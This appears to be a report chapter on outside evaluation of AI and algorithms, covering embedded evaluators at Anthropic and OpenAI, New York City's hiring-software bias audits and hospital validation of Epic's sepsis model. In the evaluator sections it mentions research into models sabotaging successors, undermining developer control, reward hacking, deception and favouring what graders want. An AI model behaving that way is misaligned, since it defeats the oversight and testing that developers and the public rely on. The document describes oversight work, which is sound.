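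Pressure for closer checks grew over the summer after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A model might also try to sabotage its successor long before anyone outside the company can use it. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but a test just before release can't prevent harm that a model does during training.

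In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12, promising evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluation.

Anthropic has also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies that signed it promised to work with outside evaluators or auditors who are independent of them. This is a much weaker promise than Altman's, since an ordinary contract to test a finished model would seem to satisfy it. Mowshowitz points out that when OpenAI announced its programme in November, it cited its accord commitments and did not mention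 Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic's first agreement was with the consulting company Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. The evaluators are supposed to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can follow a model through training, see how Anthropic makes decisions and talk to staff.

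Anthropic's share would average $200 million a year, more than 13 times the budget of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some of it may not pay for checks on Anthropic, because building capacity can also mean hiring, training and developing tools. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but favours other sources of funding in the long term. It concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

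Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information.

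Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators are meant to examine this material and report their conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluators instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the evaluators are competent and independent.

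### OpenAI's agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the main terms of these agreements with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator and developer | Payment | Access | Duration and staff | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Comparable to an employee's | Investment planned over five years; Faculty leads | — |
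| METR at Anthropic | — | Employee-like, including internal tools | Six people | Anthropic can redact but not veto; METR can disclose that redactions affected its findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | — | Selected models, training data and records; conversations with approved employees | Four months; six people | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
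| METR at OpenAI | — | Models and records from one large training run | — | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Six weeks; OpenAI approves staff | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing public on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | Model internals | — | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

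Apollo's team will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control over them or over later models. It will study whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team has six people, which is a large commitment for an organisation of Apollo's size.

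Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find a record of it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass it.

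METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within the run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed that a second assessment will cover OpenAI's monitoring.

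Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Work starts in early December 2026. Transluce can request more access during the work, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

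Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is allowed to publish results only on released models. The committee will receive the complete report, so it will know if Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users, but customers, competitors and the public won't. The publishing restriction matters more than most because one announced purpose of the OpenAI programme is to check models during training and internal use.

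Goodfire's work is harder to count as third-party assurance. The company studies the internal workings of AI models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and fix training runs. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence, but its work still mainly serves OpenAI.

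### How far OpenAI fell short of employee-like access

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking with staff helps outsiders find their blind spots. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

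OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The OpenAI evaluators will see training records and unreleased models that few outsiders could examine a year earlier. But Altman promised employee-like access, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the evaluators credible, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

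On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the OpenAI pilots look closer to the bottom two levels than the top two, because most have a fixed subject and two have a fixed end date. They also can't rule out deliberate concealment, because an evaluator who sees only selected records has to trust whoever selected them. METR's access at Anthropic is closer to what the upper levels require, if it continues.

### METR's conclusions about Anthropic

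METR's first review after the September pledges relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report and did not use the new access (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had hired the reviewers before it announced the new terms. It could redact or veto the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

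Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. It bases this partly on claims that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent many possible harms. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, but this does not replace an outside review.

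METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

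If the models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, the "low risk" verdict may not hold for the next, more capable model. Someone who read only the public report would also have thought the monitoring was better than it was.

The review is some evidence that METR will criticise a developer that can block publication. It can't show that such vetoes are harmless, because outsiders wouldn't hear about a blocked review. Removing the veto from METR's later agreement was therefore a gain, even though Anthropic had not used it to block this review.

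METR published two more documents on November 5, after an assessment with much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It said much of the redacted evidence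 was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. A company protecting a commercial advantage would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. They also can't check how METR interpreted ambiguous evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could, much as the engineering colleges repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

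The assessment had redactions, but NPR reported that it raised concern about how close leading companies were to AI that could build more powerful AI without human help, and that it led to calls for new regulation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

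The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Deciding between these accounts requires knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. A company is entitled to punish real leaks, and embedded evaluation depends on confidentiality. But whichever account is right, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders. Because Apollo must tell OpenAI when an unapproved employee contacts it, private warnings will be even less likely.

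Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the November programme unacceptable. Evaluators often need employees to tell them what a company's documents leave out. Legal protection for evaluators wouldn't help much if employees can still lose their jobs for speaking up.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Even a thorough evaluation does little for safety if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence that companies respond to evaluations. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them.

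Most findings did not call for a response from a particular company. The researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. They then searched for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction.

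They found none for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments did little better. The study documented some policy influence for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% of findings with no documented response may include some that companies acted on, because a developer counts as not responding if it fixes a fault quietly or announces a fix without crediting the evaluator. Companies have reasons to do both, since a public explanation can reveal a weakness to attackers or create legal trouble. The true response rate could be considerably higher than the documented one, but the public has no way of knowing. People who read about a serious fault usually can't find out whether it still exists.

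The study's data end before the embedded agreements began, so it doesn't show whether closer access leads to more action. It might, because Goodfire's findings go straight to the people who train OpenAI's models, and Transluce's full report goes to a board committee. But receiving a report doesn't oblige anyone to respond to it. Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs and transport. They recommend formal arrangements for companies to respond to findings, fix problems and let someone verify the fixes.

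### The dispute over independence

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked every frontier developer to embed evaluators and set out five conditions for doing so:

- Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, with full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them, give them other significant business or make any payment depend on their findings.
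- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers should be able to redact information only for a limited time and for specified reasons, such as security or privacy.
- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should be secure even if they reach them.
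- Evaluators should have the access of a highly privileged employee, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Those three organisations stood to gain work from the proposal, though its conditions would also bind them. The letter recommends the Forum's AEF-1 standard, which defines minimum conditions for outside evaluations, as an example of how to make such terms uniform. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, which will make the pilot easier to compare with others but won't remove any restrictions on it.

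None of the agreements with clear public terms meets all five conditions. OpenAI has embedded several organisations but limited their access. METR has broad access at Anthropic, but the redactions in November covered most of its best evidence. Transluce controls the text of its report, but the ban on results about internal-only models is much more restrictive than a temporary redaction.

Accenture appears to have the clearest conflict of interest under the first condition. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a commercial partnership that included joint investment in a centre for designing products based on Claude. Accenture's clients can buy these products, so a damaging evaluation of Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture is very large and does not need Anthropic's evaluation fees to survive, so it is less vulnerable than a small evaluator with one client. But the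 credit rating agencies were also large, and a few valuable customers still influenced their judgement.

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The criteria would be more convincing if Anthropic explained how the Accenture partnership meets them.

The non-profits have fewer commercial ties, but critics doubt their independence too. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has raised concerns about their donors, their staff's connections to developers and their need for future access. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight.

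An evaluator that takes no fee from developers may still feel pressure from a major donor who owns shares in one of them or has strong views about which risks matter. The letter's first condition requires evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, which should cover donors, but its specific prohibitions concern only developers. Publishing a list of large donors and their holdings in AI companies would be a simple improvement.

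Staff ties between evaluators and developers are hard to avoid because so much of the expertise is inside the developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote its October review, once worked at OpenAI. Balesni worked at Apollo Research, and Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute, before joining OpenAI. A ban on all such moves would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts, which seem more practical.

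Apollo has a further tie to OpenAI because the two have jointly researched training methods meant to prevent models from scheming against their developers. Apollo may now have to judge models that such methods helped shape. But some of the joint research found that models increasingly favoured whatever their graders seemed to want as training went on, which suggests that collaboration doesn't always produce flattering results.

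Critics' best-founded worry is probably that evaluators depend on companies for future access, because this affects even evaluators who accept no money. Transluce's pilot should finish around mid-January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment early that year but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its report while OpenAI decides how much access to grant next. That creates a temptation to soften the report, similar to the one a credit rating agency faces when it hopes to keep a client.

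The evaluators respond mainly by disclosing the limits on their work. Apollo considers its right to explain those limits essential to its agreement, and Transluce will report every refused request for access. Since well before the September pledges, METR has disclosed whether companies could veto or redact its work. These disclosures let readers discount a report based on poor access, but they don't show what the evaluator would have found with better access, or whether it softened its wording to protect its relationship with the company.

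METR's published reviews so far show little sign of leniency. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, and in November it disagreed with the company about a warning threshold. It still received employee-like access in between. It is encouraging that one developer tolerated criticism over six months, but that developer could stop tolerating it.

### What the agreements leave out

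None of these agreements covers Google, Meta, Microsoft, Musk's SpaceX, any Chinese developer or any smaller developer. Google and Meta gave METR access to internal models in early 2026, so embedding evaluators there would build on earlier work. The September statements by Hassabis, Musk and Nadella committed their companies to less than a signed agreement would. The few organisations able to do this work might struggle to staff teams at many more companies.

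Outside evaluators only partly cover OpenAI's internal models. METR's first assessment there concerns a single training run, Apollo sees selected models, and Transluce can't publish anything about models OpenAI hasn't released. Anthropic's models get broader scrutiny, but redactions can keep the public from learning what supports the conclusions.

Nearly all of the outside evaluators' work concerns loss of control over AI, automated research, biological risks and the safeguards against them. The announced assessments do not focus on unequal treatment of social groups, privacy, energy use, the sources of training data or the working conditions of data labellers. The Center for Democracy and Technology has warned that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

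This is a missed opportunity, because only the developer has the facts on some of these subjects. An evaluator with an employee's access could look up how much computing power a training run used, or what contractors paid the people who labelled its data. Adding a few such questions to an existing agreement would cost little compared with placing a team inside the company.

Harm to children and other vulnerable users would be more difficult to study this way, because evaluators would need records of real conversations, and the access demanded in the open letter excludes customers' sensitive data. That exclusion protects users' privacy, so evaluators would need a safe way to analyse the records, such as running approved searches that return only totals.

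## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires outside bias audits of AI that employers use in hiring and promotion. The audits check for unequal treatment of social groups, a harm that the embedded evaluators mostly do not assess. The law has been in force since July 2023 and was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

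The law covers software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends candidates, but only if the employer relies on it heavily enough. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), this means the employer uses the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. Software that only screens applications can be covered, even if a person makes the final choice. But the law does not apply if a recruiter gives the software's score the same weight as an interview.

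Employers and employment agencies cannot use a tool unless it has been audited within the past year. The vendor that built the software does not have to arrange an audit. The auditor cannot have helped develop or distribute the tool, and cannot work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The organisations under scrutiny still choose and pay the auditor, as bond issuers do with rating agencies.

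The employer must post a summary on the careers section of its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate each group's impact ratio, which is the share of its applicants the tool selected divided by the share for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor does the same for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

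US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires no particular ratio, so the employer in the example could publish its 0.75 and keep using the tool, though that would give evidence to anyone suing it under federal discrimination law.

The ratio does not measure accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for competence in English. The audit also does not cover age or disability. In 2023 a tutoring company settled a federal case over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and an audit under the New York law would not have tested for that.

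Even for sex and race, the audit's ratio can be misleading. Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them, and for these the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women did, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight are men and two are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

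Missing data can matter just as much. Suppose that in the first example another 20 applicants did not state their sex and were all women. If the tool rejected them all, women's true selection rate would be 24 out of 100 and the ratio would be 0.60. If it selected them all, women would have done better than men. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) allowed for applicants whose sex or race was unknown and found that tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule.

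Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, and the reverse at another, the pooled impact ratio is 1.00 although each employer's own ratio is 0.60.

One selection can greatly change the impact ratio for a small group. In the city's example audit, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule therefore lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they still report the group's size and selection rate. This is statistically sensible, but it means the audits provide the least information about the smallest groups.

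### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested whether a job applicant could find employers' bias audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for them at 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The final count was 18 employers with a posted audit and 13 with a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

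The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

Nobody can tell how many of the other 373 employers should have posted an audit. Some may not have used hiring software at all. Others may have judged that their software influenced decisions too little to be covered by the law, which offers no formal way to challenge that judgement. Still others may have been waiting for an auditor or hiding a bad result. Two employers could use identical software and the law could cover only one of them, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

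Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that obey the law but not those that break it. When the team followed up by email, 23 of the 26 employers that replied said the law did not apply to them. An employer with no hiring software would be silent too, so applicants can't treat silence as a bad sign, which the unravelling argument requires them to do.

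A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues found more audits but left the same uncertainty. By November 2024 they had spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which covered 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of it may fall outside the law's definition. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers had overwritten old reports by posting new ones at the same web address.

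### What auditors said about their clients

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the audit business for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024). Wright and colleagues report that several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Interviewees also thought that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fell short of the four-fifths rule. Yet of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

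Selective publication is consistent with both the auditors' impressions and the high published ratios. But the impressions are not a count, and the ratios might be high for other reasons, such as measurement errors. At least one employer took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It did not explain why, and may have stopped using the tool in the city.

An employer has a sound commercial reason to hide a poor audit result. A single violation that continued all year would cost at most $547,500, and only if the city noticed and acted. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit would help the plaintiff. These employers may be following their lawyers' advice, unlike bond issuers, who withheld low ratings to get a better price.

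Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that they had trouble obtaining the data they needed, according to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the interviews. Most employers lease their hiring software, so the vendor controls its inner workings and training data, and neither the employer nor the auditor usually has direct access to them. The auditors also worried that the law allowed cherry-picking. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes, for example, that an audit may exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if it discloses the choice. An employer could therefore improve its ratio without looking for a more lenient auditor.

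### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

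According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. One company could account for several of them. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all had made some visible effort to comply. The comparison shows that the city missed faults in the audits it read, but it does not cover employers that published nothing.

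The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and received very few. When state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a perfect helpline would not have helped much, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them or how much weight the employer gave it.

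According to the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, and the administration that passed the law gave it no new resources. The department could ask the city's technology office for help, but the Comptroller found that it seldom did when judging possible violations.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which was true but not reassuring, because it had hardly looked for any. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations that don't rely on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had identified.

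### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become more assertive. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in January 2026, and the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, expanded the department's budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools, pricing models and chatbots. In October Levine set out a strategy for AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

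Hiring audits do not seem to have been an early priority. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described enforcement of Local Law 144 as quiet and listed only the law's original duties. A newer city law, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own workforce but does not change what private employers must do.

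### Paid auditors and voluntary clients

Local Law 144 created work for paid auditors but let employers decide whether they needed one. Gujarat's regulator knew which plants had to file a report, so it could at least count those that didn't, but New York has no list of the employers that need an audit. Assigning auditors at random or paying them from a common fund would therefore achieve less in New York than in Gujarat, because an employer that considers itself exempt never deals with an auditor.

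Wright and colleagues would remove most of that discretion by covering any software that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer uses it. They would also collect all reports in one public place. They acknowledge that the broader definition would take away a reason employers now have to rely less on software. But it would let the city check compliance by looking at which software an employer had bought, instead of how much weight recruiters say they give it.

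From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants and employees about automated tools, but it will not require audits. Courts hearing discrimination claims may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias, which gives employers some reason to test. New York's law, by contrast, can punish employers that test and publish honestly. The public may learn even less in Connecticut, though, because nobody there has to publish the results.

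### Whether the audits changed anything

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it may have worked in ways the missing reports don't capture. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change the industry by making vendors' customers measure their results and ask whether they need the tools. One employer told them it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City but still used it elsewhere. Within a month of the law taking effect, five vendors had published audits, though the law didn't require them to. Presumably their customers had asked for audits, or the vendors expected them to ask.

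The law also encouraged firms to make audits easier to produce. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas.ai, built to automate the required tests. Cheaper audits should persuade more employers to comply, but complying requires only a narrow set of calculations.

None of this shows that hiring became fairer. A vendor may publish an audit because the result is flattering, so high published ratios could mean either that the tools are better or that poor results went unpublished. An employer that abandons its software returns to human recruiters, whose bias no law requires anyone to measure. Determining whether hiring became fairer would take repeated audits of the same tools over several years, including the results that employers now withhold.

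## Testing of clinical AI in hospitals

An average result for a medical AI model can hide large differences between hospitals, just as a pooled hiring audit can hide differences between employers. To learn whether a model works on its own patients, a hospital has to compare the model's predictions with those patients' outcomes, a process called local validation.

Results vary partly because hospitals treat different patients. Suppose a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, catches 60% of cases at every hospital and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If 7% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, then among 1,000 patients the model catches 42 of the 70 cases and raises 93 false alarms, so 31% of its alerts are right. If only 2% develop sepsis, it catches 12 of 20 cases and raises 98 false alarms, so 11% are right. The model distinguishes patients who develop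 sepsis from those who don't equally well in both hospitals, but staff at the second may soon start to ignore it.

Hospitals also differ in their records and routines. A model might learn to treat a blood test ordered at 3 a.m. as a sign that a doctor is worried, which would cause errors in a hospital that tests every patient overnight.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, the leading American seller of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were right, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*,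 so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so random guessing would give 0.5.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the lower score to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on such a test by detecting that doctors have already started treatment. The Michigan team excluded scores from after that point. The study is therefore better evidence that vendors can choose an easy test than that a model's performance differs between hospitals. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on evaluating medical AI, instead treats the lower score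 as an example of a model failing on a new population.

A later study provides better evidence of differences between hospitals. In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits, using the same method at four health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four, but the results varied between them.

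| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases than Emory did. The model seemed to work better on patients who arrived with sepsis than on those who developed it in hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Hospital routines also mattered, because Epic advises against using first-hour scores until the results of a standard blood count are available. As a result, 30% of Michigan's cases met the definition of sepsis before the model could give a usable score, compared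 with 10% at Emory.

The study did not measure whether the model saved lives. It may also have overstated the model's accuracy, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. But recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, so any such effect was probably small.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. No large outside test of the second version appeared until more than three years after its release. The researchers could run it because they worked with health systems that used the model. Such a test is not strictly third-party assurance, since the hospital is a user, but other hospitals can rely on the published results.

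### Which clinical AI the FDA reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, including software that analyses scans. Federal law exempts some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not images or similar signals, and it must support a decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let clinicians check the basis for its advice so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains.

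In January 2026 the FDA interpreted the exemption more broadly. It now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation if only one is "clinically appropriate", a term it did not define. The new guidance also no longer strictly rules out risk scores, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

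It is unclear whether sepsis alerts count as devices. The FDA used to treat support for time-critical decisions as a sign that software was a device, but the National Law Review reports that it has dropped this criterion. However, Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* describes an FDA example in which software that estimates future heart risk can be exempt but becomes a device if it predicts imminent events. A warning that a patient will develop sepsis within hours seems closer to predicting an imminent event.

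Whether other software is a device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for diagnosis or treatment usually falls outside FDA review, even if doctors and patients ask it medical questions. So does a tool that only records a consultation and drafts the notes.

Many hospitals use these less regulated tools. Documentation tools were the most common use of AI in a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, reported in Richwine, Everson and Nong's *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026).

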